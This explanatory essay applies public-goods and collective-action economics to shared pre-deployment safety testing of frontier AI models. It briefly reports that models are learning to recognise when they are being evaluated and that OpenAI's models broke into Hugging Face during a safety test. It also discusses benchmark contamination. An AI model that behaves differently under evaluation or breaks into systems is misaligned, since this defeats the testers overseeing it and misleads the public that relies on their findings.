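# Free riding in shared AI safety testing: who contributes models, findings and money, and who relies on others

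## Shared safety testing and what free riding on it means

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. A developer here is a company that trains general-purpose models, and the "frontier developers", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. Each runs its own tests. Several have also let outsiders test unreleased models, shared some of the findings, and helped with tests and standards that other companies use too. Much of the benefit of that work goes to people who did not contribute to it. Economists expect such work to attract too little effort because each party would rather the others did it, a problem they call free riding.

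The UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a fair picture of what testers do. The institute, a government body, is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff test whether a model would help somebody misuse chemistry or biology or break into computer systems, whether it can carry out long chains of actions without a human, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. The cheapest tests are automated: the model answers a set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. In harder tests, testers give the model software tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Human experts also try to get harmful help from the model, which testers call red teaming. The slowest tests compare people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet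 search.

The institute estimates that the automated tests take a few days, a standard round with manual work takes one to two weeks, and the most extensive round takes several weeks. A developer with a finished model may see those weeks as lost sales.

Outside testers have less reason to flatter the model than the developer's own staff, and they try attacks that the developer did not think of. The institute cautioned that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe. So shared testing produces information about risk, and the value of that information depends on who gets it and what they do with it.

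### What a developer can contribute

The most obvious contribution is access to a model. The developer lets testers use it before the public can, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed so that they can also see capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Access goes mostly to government testing institutes and independent assessors such as METR and Apollo Research, and rarely to competitors. The main American recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Britain, Parliament heard in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give AISI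 recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Findings are a separate contribution, because a developer can open its model to testers and still keep the results private. A finding might be a trick that defeats a safeguard, or a dangerous ability that nobody expected in a model of that size. The developer of the tested model usually gets to use the finding first. The UK government, for example, describes AISI's results as a way to strengthen safeguards in partnership with the companies. But the developer can also pass a finding to competitors, a government institute or the public. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety.

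Participants can also contribute tests and tools, including question sets, simulated computer networks, grading programs, and the software that runs them. If the maker publishes them, everyone gets them, including competitors. AISI published Inspect, the framework in which it writes its own tests. A developer can also publish its tests and tools, or it can share a test privately with a single assessor.

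Companies give money and staff to industry bodies such as the FMF, to independent assessors, and to joint work on standards. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each signatory promises to work with an external auditor or evaluator and to meet regularly with the others to establish standards. The accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The fee a company pays its own auditor mostly buys a check on its own model, while the engineers it sends to the standards meetings are much closer to a shared contribution.

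### Public goods and the two-developer example

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot withhold from anyone. A published test for biological risk comes close. Access to an unreleased model does not, because the developer decides who gets it and the testers' hours are limited. We therefore need to establish which of the four contributions are public goods before applying the theory to them. Spillover is a broader term for a benefit or harm that one party's action brings to others who neither pay nor are paid for it. If one developer's test exposes a weakness that its competitors' models share, and they fix theirs, the competitors have benefited from a spillover.

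A party free rides when it benefits from a shared good but contributes less than it would if a rule bound everyone to contribute. Because its contribution is measured against its own choice under such a rule, a developer can give less than another without free riding, or give a lot and still free ride.

Suppose developers A and B can each spend $6 million on shared tests, and each contribution produces tests worth $4 million to A and $4 million to B. If both pay, each spends $6 million and receives tests worth $8 million, a gain of $2 million. If only A pays, A loses $2 million, while B gains $4 million without spending anything. In each cell below, A's result comes first, in millions of dollars.

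| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not pay** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 4 by holding back and 2 by paying. If B does not pay, A gets 0 by holding back and loses 2 by paying. Holding back is better by 2 in both cases, and B's reasoning is identical, so neither pays. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its own choice alone. Yet both would prefer the top left cell, where both pay. This pattern is called a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly, neither developer is free riding when neither pays, because the other has funded nothing to rely on. Both are trying to free ride, and the result is underprovision, since spending 6 more on tests would bring 8 of benefit.

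Whether free riding is a problem depends on v, the value of one contribution to each developer. If v is above 6, each developer would pay for a contribution whatever the other did, because its own benefit exceeds the cost of 6. If v is below 3, the two developers together gain less than 6, so they are right not to build the tests. Private and joint interests conflict only when v is between 3 and 6. Much of the argument about AI developers depends on the value of v, which nobody outside the companies knows.

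Using only two companies as the example is also slightly misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that if there are only two parties, and they can coordinate on whether to act together, neither can free ride unless the other is in effect altruistic. An offer of "I pay if you pay" leaves only the top left and bottom right cells, where both pay or neither does, and it is easy to see which is better. With more parties, a deal can survive without one of them, which gives each a reason to stay out. How far that matters for a handful of developers is a question for the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Even with two companies, each would need to see whether the other had paid, and the deal would have to be legal.

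### Free riding and racing

People who worry about AI companies skimping on safety are usually thinking of racing rather than free riding. A free rider leaves shared work to others, while a racer cuts the safety work on its own model to be first. Both lead to too little testing, and both can be prisoner's dilemmas, which is probably why writers confuse them.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, is the standard early statement of the racing story. They define responsible development as testing a system's safety and security, assessing its effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails. This takes money and time, and product markets normally reward some of it. They thought the reward was weaker in AI than in other industries because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is,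 much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and there was little regulation in 2019.

Competition then makes things worse. A company that trims its safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race at the others' expense, so they trim theirs too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. "Cooperating" here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing in everything else. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, describes a hypothetical company that has not adequately tested its image recognition model in real conditions. The company releases the model after limited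 in-house tests because it fears that a competitor will reach the market first.

They also give a rule for when a company should cooperate. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating. It should cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it alone defects, and d when both defect. Five things therefore help: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when everybody defects.

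Putting in the numbers from the table gives 4p − 2 on the left and 4p on the right, so paying is worse by 2 whatever p is. In a single round of the common-tests example, trust therefore makes no difference, and only a change in the payoffs would help. This is bleaker than the general picture in the 2019 paper, which also warns that one-round games exaggerate the difficulty. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, and a company that expects retaliation next year has a reason to pay this year.

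*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model of how the number of competitors affects risk. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, where two of the three researchers work. She said a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken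 part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This result comes from a theoretical model and does not measure how any actual developer divided its budget. It does show how a race for the prize of being first can occur alongside a spillover, in which one firm's haste harms everyone else. Neither requires a shared pool of tests to which someone fails to contribute.

Free riding can happen without a race to release. Suppose A and B sell to different customers, so release dates do not matter, and each must also decide whether to spend three more weeks testing its own model before release. Those weeks are worth 3 to the developer after costs, because they spare it a recall, and nothing to anybody else. Both developers do the extra testing, but neither pays the 6 for common tests.

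Suppose now that A and B sell to the same customers, so whichever releases first takes business worth 5 from the other. Suppose also that a law requires both to pay the 6, so the common tests get built. If B spends three weeks testing its own model, A gains 3 by testing its own and 5 by skipping. If B skips, A loses 2 by testing (3 minus the 5 of lost business) and breaks even by skipping. So both skip, and each ends up 3 worse off than if both had tested. This is a race without free riding, because the skipped tests would have benefited only the developer that ran them.

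Published models also separate racing from free riding on safety work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither can affect. Neither firm does safety work, so neither can free ride on the other's, yet racing at full speed can be an equilibrium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also holds safety effort fixed. It tries to measure separately the effects of a prize contest among three labs and of a spillover, in which each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Assuming a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Assuming a 25 percent risk, it closes 69 percent. Averaging over the order in which the two forces are removed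 lowers the contest's share to 65 and 44 percent, respectively.

Those figures call for some caution, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs in the model race as fast as the scenario assumed. The contest therefore had to account for whatever the other forces did not explain. The distinction still holds, and it matters in practice. A fund for common tests would not change the prize for speed. The White House accord does not slow the race in Gan's model either, because its audits leave each lab with as much to gain from speeding up as before.

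Free riding can even weaken a race. Askell and colleagues observe that a company that enters a market late can free-ride on the leader's research and development. Where that works well, companies gain less from being first, and so have less reason to cut safety to get there. Some writers also doubt that racing is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* disputes the payoffs, arguing that holding back may serve an actor's own interest if racing raises everybody's risks, provokes the opponent into racing and wins less than its advocates expect.

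### What would count as evidence

A small contribution alone is little evidence that a company is free riding, because the company may put a low value on the good. If v is below 3 in the example, it would choose to give nothing under a binding rule as well. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, a model of whether researchers follow ethical guidelines, make the same point using perceived risk. When a group fails to cooperate, each member loses a share of its wealth that depends on how likely and how severe the members think the consequences are. If they put either at zero, contributing only reduces a member's wealth, so by their own estimate there is no dilemma. But a real free rider would also claim to see little value in the tests, so what a company says about their value is weak evidence of whether it is free riding.

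A company that doesn't contribute may be unable to. Antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding, can make lawyers wary of letting rival companies exchange information. Some findings are too dangerous to share, and smaller companies may lack the staff. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You (2025)*, a proposal for public testing exercises, describes firms that build applications on other companies' models as "unable or unwilling" to run state-of-the-art tests, trusting that the underlying model is safe enough. Only the unwilling firms could be free riding, but they look the same to outsiders as firms that are unable to run the tests.

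It is also hard to measure how much a company contributes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work (2025)* notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably serves both. The same paper cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence of neglect. They may well be, but rushing tests of its own model suggests that a firm is racing competitors rather than free riding on them. Some contributions are not visible to outsiders. In September 2026 the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what companies were asked to do or which of them had done it.

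A convincing case that a company is free riding would need to show that it benefits from the shared work, that it could legally and practically have contributed more, and that it would have done so if the others had been bound to contribute too. The last is the hardest to show. One sign would be a developer cutting its own spending on shared tests when a competitor or a government raises theirs, which economists call crowding out. Another would be an offer to pay into a fund if everyone else does. General support for regulation is a weaker sign, because a developer that sacrifices safety to keep up with rivals also has reason to want rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that common constraints reduce the pressure to make that sacrifice. A developer that backs a compulsory levy for shared tests but gives nothing to a voluntary one would be a much clearer case.

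## Which testing resources are public goods

The example of developers A and B assumed that once A had paid for a test, B could use it as freely as A. Some of what testers use and produce works like that. But a tester cannot spend the same hour working for two companies, and only the people who have a secret test can use it, so developers cannot free ride on testers' time or secret tests in the same way.

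### How much of a shared good is enough

The standard definition of a public good comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). It distinguishes goods that one person can consume only by leaving less for others from collective consumption goods, which each person can use without reducing anyone else's use. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, notes that the article gave no examples of either kind. Samuelson gave some a year later, with bread as an example of the first kind and national defence and an outdoor circus as collective consumption goods.

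Somebody buying bread compares the price of another loaf with what the loaf is worth to them. One more unit of a collective good serves everybody at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and its value to all users added together. Supply is efficient when

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G),

where G is the amount of the good, MBᵢ(G) is what one more unit is worth to user i, and MC(G) is what that unit costs.

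Suppose shared tests come in packages that cost $6 million each, and each additional package is worth less than the last. All figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Package | Worth to each developer | Worth to two developers | Worth to three developers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 16 | 24 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

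Two developers should build three packages between them. Either one acting alone would pay for only the first, because the second is worth 5 to it, less than it costs. The third package, worth 4 to each, is the contribution in the earlier example. If another developer with the same values joins, the fourth package's total value equals its cost, so the efficient number rises to four, while each developer alone would still buy only one. This gap grows with the number of users. The total should also include the value to everyone outside the industry whom an unsafe model might hurt, so the efficient amount is probably larger than even a perfectly run club of developers would choose.

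*Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture by Bergstrom (2002), uses a two-person example to show that the efficient amount of a public good can change when income moves from one person to the other. This is because how much people are willing to pay for more of the good usually depends on how much money they have. The effect mostly doesn't matter among companies that value everything in terms of profit. It does matter when the public's willingness to pay is also counted, since poorer people can offer less money for the same protection.

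Samuelson also saw the problem with simply asking users what a public good is worth to them. He wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", a passage quoted in Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017). A developer that expects to pay according to its answer will say that shared tests are worth little to it.

### Rivalry, exclusion and the four kinds of good

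Samuelson defined a public good as non-rival, meaning that one party's use doesn't leave less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Richard Musgrave with adding a second criterion in 1959, that the good be non-excludable, meaning that the supplier can't keep people from using it. Most economists now require a public good to be both non-rival and non-excludable.

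Two other kinds of good meet only one of the two conditions for a public good. James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs dealt with goods that many members can enjoy together but that outsiders can be kept from using, such as a cinema. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. A fish stock is the usual example, because it is hard to keep boats away and every catch leaves fewer fish.

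| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier can keep people out** | *Private good:* a tester's time | *Club good:* a restricted test set; a confidential list of ways past a model's safeguards |
| **Supplier cannot keep people out** | *Common-pool resource:* a published benchmark; the industry's reputation for safety | *Public good:* a published testing method |

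Few real goods fit neatly into one cell. In a remark that opens Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), Buchanan doubted that any good met the extreme definition of a collective good. Samuelson conceded to his critics that much of what governments provide is a blend of his two extremes. Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, stresses that exclusion depends on technology and institutions as well as on the good itself. This matters for safety testing because whoever writes a test can choose to publish it or keep it private, whereas a country's army cannot choose whom in the country it defends.

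Published testing methods are the easiest resource to classify as a public good. When a second company runs Inspect, the UK institute's testing framework, the first company loses nothing, and the institute could not realistically take back the copies. Publishing a method may make it somewhat less effective, though a method is much harder to spoil this way than a list of questions. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them, and a model trained on descriptions of a test could recognise it more easily.

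AI developers share a reputation for safety, and any one of them can damage it for the rest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety test. If buyers and legislators respond by distrusting AI companies in general, an accident at OpenAI will have hurt Anthropic and Google too. No company can stop a careless competitor from benefiting from the industry's reputation. Unlike the fish in a shared fishery, a reputation isn't used up by honest use, but careless members can damage both.

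### How a published benchmark wears out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A published benchmark resembles a public good because any number of companies can download it and testing one model leaves the questions intact for the next, but it becomes less reliable once models train on it. A model that has seen the questions and answers can repeat them from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same type. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without cheating, for example when somebody posts the answers on a website and a developer collects that page with the rest of its training data.

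Suppose developer A trains on a published benchmark and developer B does not. B can still use the questions to learn about its own model, but it can no longer show a customer that its 70 percent, earned without training on them, is better than A's memorised 90 percent. If the answers then spread across the web and into B's next training run, B loses the internal use too. The questions are therefore indirectly rival, because training on them makes everyone's scores less informative.

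High scores alone don't prove contamination. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent, companies may be training on the benchmark. But the models may also have improved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years were reaching their ceiling in months. One way to check is to give a model new questions of the same kind and difficulty, since its score will drop if it memorised the old ones.

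A benchmark spoiled by overuse can't recover through disuse the way a fish stock can, so somebody has to pay for new questions. If they publish those too, everyone else can use them for free. Overuse of the old test therefore creates an ordinary free-rider problem over its replacement.

### Keeping the questions secret

The AILuminate benchmark is designed to avoid this. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, built it to measure how often a chatbot gives a dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answer in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 uses two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from one pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, of which a tenth is public and the rest is available on request. MLCommons grades models on the other set, which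 it keeps confidential. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to check whether models do worse on questions they could not have seen.

The grading software is also secret. It combines several AI models that judge whether each answer breaks the rules. A developer with a copy could use it to block every flagged answer before it reached the user, and get a perfect score for a chatbot that wasn't perfectly safe. MLCommons doesn't let developers run the official test on demand, and it can permanently ban a model whose developer breaks its rules, for instance by tuning the model to refuse whole topics on the hazard list.

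According to their appendix on possible failures, a licence forbade training on the practice prompts, but MLCommons had no signed agreements with developers to back this up and did not search the web for leaked test questions. A more basic difficulty is that a model has to receive a question to answer it, so if the model runs on its developer's computers, the secret prompts pass through them. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in August that addresses this problem, in which MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others test a small Gemini model on confidential benchmarks inside what the company calls a privacy-preserving environment.

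Keeping the test questions secret turns a common-pool resource into something closer to a club good. MLCommons decides who sees which questions, and grading one more model doesn't make the test less useful as long as nothing leaks, but outsiders must largely trust that the hidden questions are good. The published grades remain a public good, since a company that gave nothing to the project can read them and use them to choose a supplier.

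Possible misuse is a further reason to restrict access to a biological test. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments with viruses. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but the knowledge it measures could still help somebody do harm. The full test has 279 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which left out the 172 that need images. Giving the questions only to a club of vetted developers and testers protects the public from misuse of the answers, as well as protecting the scores from contamination.

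In Buchanan's theory of clubs, each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but adds some crowding. For a club that shares a secret test, the crowding is mostly the risk of a leak. Suppose a test costs $12 million, the members split the bill equally, and each member adds a leak risk that costs every member $0.5 million. With n members, each one bears a cost of 12/n + 0.5n, in millions of dollars. This is $5 million with four members, $4.9 million with five and $5 million with six, so the best size is five. If a leak would mainly hurt the public, members who consider only their own costs will admit too many others.

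Many developers can also use the same list of known ways past a model's safeguards to repair their own models without getting in each other's way. More is at stake with this list, because attackers can use it too until the repairs are finished. Publishing it would provide a public good to developers but endanger everyone else, which is a reason to share it only within a closed group, as members of the FMF have agreed to do. An entry loses most of its value once developers have fixed the weakness, so members benefit from sharing quickly as well as widely.

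### Testers' time and access

A skilled tester's time is a private good, even when the testing is meant to benefit the public. A week spent on one company's model is unavailable to other companies, and the tester can turn a company away.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, describes shortages of time, model access and computing power. Some testers said they now had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reached before they could finish large or thorough tests. The computing power for harder tests was also becoming too expensive. These testers' accounts don't show how common the problems are, but shorter windows would matter if they are common, because the UK institute estimates that a few days is enough for automated tests but too little for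 a standard round with manual work.

Only the shared connection involves crowding in the economist's sense, because each query one tester sends uses up part of an allowance the others need. Among the testers the developer has admitted, that allowance is a common-pool resource. The developer could raise the cap by supplying more computing. It also decides how long testing lasts, and a short testing period may result more from the race to release than from any shortage of testers. Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers have to stay on good terms with them. A common fund would pay for more testers and more computing, but it would not by itself give testers more time before a launch.

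Rising costs also limit how freely a published test can be used. Anyone can copy the questions, but somebody has to pay for the computers to run them on a large model. Writing the questions can also be expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark in which models would have to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. Publishing the benchmark would also disclose the flaws, so its makers could hardly recover that money by releasing it and asking for donations.

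### Is AI safety as a whole a public good?

Writers on AI policy often make the broader claim that AI safety itself is a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that a company bears the cost of making its models safer, while people all over the world benefit, whether or not they are its customers. Companies and governments therefore both have reason to free ride. The paper compares AI safety with a stable climate and the control of infectious disease.

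The result of successful AI safety work fits the definition of a public good. If careful work prevents a catastrophe, nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and one person's survival takes nothing from anyone else. The resources used for that work fit the definition much less well. Blomquist and colleagues say that computing power, research money and skilled people are both rival and excludable, and that the tools for making AI safe may be as well. Calling safety a public good therefore describes who benefits from success, but doesn't settle whether a given test, tester or list is a public good.

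Safety work comes closest to being a public good where most of the victims would be outsiders. Other safety work is a private feature of a product. A bank that buys a chatbot wants it not to reveal customers' data or give advice that gets the bank sued. It will pay more for a model that avoids these failures, and the developer needn't give that benefit to anyone who doesn't buy. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's overall grade partly for people asking "Should I buy this system?", and a credible grade would ease a problem Askell and colleagues raised in 2019, that buyers cannot judge how safe a model is. Among the hazards AILuminate covers, the bank has good commercial reasons to care about privacy and defamation. It has much weaker ones to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the likely victims are not its customers in particular.

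The other objection is that some safety knowledge also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for seeing how a model works may help its developer both supervise it and build a stronger one, and work on reliability improves the product directly. Developers therefore have their own reasons to pay for such work, so there may be no shortage of it. But they also have a reason to keep the results from competitors, and a government may not want the results to reach a rival country. The paper classifies testing protocols as fairly cleanly separable from capability work, but not evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning. That seems right, though someone could use even a simple test of a dangerous skill as a target for training a model to have it.

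The authors also warn that the label could backfire. A company may do less safety research if it expects to bear the cost and have to share its advances. And if everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame.

### Where the free-rider model fits

The two-developer table applies to published methods and new public benchmarks. Every developer can use them no matter who pays for them, so each gains by waiting for another to pay.

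The example needs changing for a restricted test, where a developer that pays can shut out one that doesn't. Each contribution still costs 6 and is worth 4 to each developer with access. If only A pays, A still loses 2, but B now gets 0 instead of 4. B would get 2 by paying too, so it should pay if A does. If A doesn't pay, B shouldn't either, because paying alone loses 2. Both paying and neither paying are therefore stable outcomes, and B's choice depends on how likely it thinks A is to pay, which made no difference in the original example. If A pays with probability p, B expects 4p − 2 from paying and 0 from holding back, so it should pay if p is above one half. Exclusion is also wasteful, because it denies a developer a benefit that would have cost almost nothing to provide.

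Developers can spoil a published benchmark by training on its questions, because customers can then no longer use it to compare models. Suppose there are two developers, and each one that trains on the questions gains extra sales worth 3 but costs both developers 2. Each is better off by 1 if it trains on them, whatever the other does, but if both do, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but a larger fund for benchmarks would not remove the temptation to train on them. Secrecy or enforceable limits on use might, and Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern fisheries and forests is a better guide to such limits than Samuelson's condition. The industry's reputation has the same problem, since a developer can gain from conduct that damages it for everyone.

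A developer that buys two weeks of testers' time gets all of it, and its competitors get none. The developer may still buy too little, because it ignores the benefit to everyone a dangerous model could hurt. This spillover to the public would leave testing underprovided even if there were only one developer in the world.

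## Olson's argument applied to a handful of developers

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that the members of a group won't necessarily work together for something that would benefit them all, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal. So developers may not jointly pay for better shared tests, even if every one of them would gain. But Olson made a partial exception for small groups. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the exception may matter more here than the rule.

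Olson assumed that each member of a group weighs its own gains against its own costs, and he thought altruism was rare where money is at stake. The group wants what Olson called a collective good, one that nobody can withhold from any member, so each would prefer the others to pay. Each member also decides independently, treating what the others give as fixed. The first unit of the good is usually expensive because somebody has to set up an organisation and negotiate who pays, which gets harder as the group grows.

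Olson concluded from this that a large group won't act in its common interest unless somebody compels its members to contribute or offers them a separate reward for doing so. In a small group, one member's own benefit may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

### When one member pays for everybody

Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one particular member. That member receives F × V, so it gains by paying the whole bill itself if

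F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V.

A member that buys any of the good keeps buying until its share of the group's gain from another unit (F times that gain) equals the unit's cost. Under Samuelson's condition, the group should continue until the whole gain equals the cost. A member with a 30 percent share stops when the next unit would still bring the group more than three times what it costs. So a small group may get some of the good, but usually too little.

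Olson sorted groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member satisfies the condition above, and the group will probably get the good without any organisation. In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but there are few enough members to notice whether any one of them contributes. This group may get the good, but only with some agreement among its members. A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody else, and it will not get the good without compulsion or separate rewards.

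Olson distinguished intermediate from latent groups by what members can observe about each other, so the number of members doesn't fully determine a group's type. An organisation can change what members can observe by publishing what each one contributed.

### Six developers and one shared test

Suppose a shared test costs $12 million and is worth $60 million to six developers together. A developer would gain by paying for it alone only if its share of the benefit exceeded the threshold C/V, which is 20 percent here. If the benefit is spread equally, each developer gets $10 million, or about 17 percent, so none pays for the test alone. The six are what Olson calls an intermediate group. Any two could split the cost, each paying $6 million for a benefit of $10 million, but each developer would rather be one of the four that pay nothing.

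Now suppose the developers have unequal stakes. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Share of benefit | Benefit | Net result if it pays alone | Net result if another pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 15% | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 | 12% | 7.2 | −4.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8% | 4.8 | −7.2 | 4.8 |

Developers 1 and 2 are both above 20 percent, so either would pay for the test rather than go without it, which makes the group privileged in Olson's sense. But Developer 1 does three times as well if the other pays instead, and Developer 2 five times as well, so each may wait for the other to pay.

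Olson noted in a footnote that members of a privileged group might all refuse to pay because each wrongly assumes that another will, but he doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which holding back needn't be a mistake. One volunteer is enough to provide the good for everybody, and if nobody volunteers, everybody loses. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. A player should volunteer if nobody else will and hold back if somebody else will. Diekmann (1993) extended the game to players with unequal stakes and gave the privileged members of Olson's group as one application.

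The game between Developers 1 and 2 has two stable outcomes in which exactly one of them pays, but they need a way to settle which one. If they can't coordinate, there is a third equilibrium in which each pays with some probability. Suppose that if both pay, each spends the full 12 on its own version and the second version adds nothing. Developer 1 gets 6 if it pays. If it holds back, it gets on average 18 times the probability that Developer 2 pays. These payoffs must be equal in this equilibrium, so Developer 2 pays with probability one third. Developer 2 gets 3 if it pays and on average 15 times the probability that Developer 1 pays if it holds back, so Developer 1 pays with probability one fifth. The chance that neither pays is then 2/3 × 4/5, or about 53 percent.

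On average, each developer does no better in this equilibrium than if it had paid the whole bill itself. If they split the bill, they would end up with 12 and 9 instead of 6 and 3. Oddly, the developer with more to gain pays less often, because each developer's probability of paying has to leave the other indifferent between paying and not paying. I would be surprised if real companies behaved like that, and the 53 percent chance that neither pays is best read as a warning that the bill can go unpaid even when a developer is willing to pay it.

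Adding more players who would each volunteer if nobody else did makes it more likely that nobody volunteers. In Diekmann's formula, that chance is (K/U) raised to the power n/(n − 1), for n identical players, a benefit of U and a cost of K. If the cost is two thirds of the benefit, the chance is 44 percent with two players and 61 percent with six.

Unlike the players in this game, developers can talk to each other, and they can contribute later if they see that nobody has contributed yet. Contributing later helps less when models change every few months, because a test that arrives a year late may be useless for the models it was meant for.

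### Do the small exploit the great?

If Developer 1 gives in and pays, it bears the whole cost for 30 percent of the benefit. Its net gain is 6, the same as that of Developer 5, which has a third of its stake and paid nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but denied that the word carried any moral judgment. Bargaining does little to correct it, because if Developer 1 threatened to withdraw its money unless the others helped, it would lose more than any of them by carrying out the threat.

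Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested the idea on NATO. Deterring an attack protects all the allies, so within the alliance it is close to a public good. Larger allies value it more, and the theory predicts that they will spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, as well as more money. They ranked 14 members by gross national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49, which was barely statistically significant. Data for 1960 gave 0.635.

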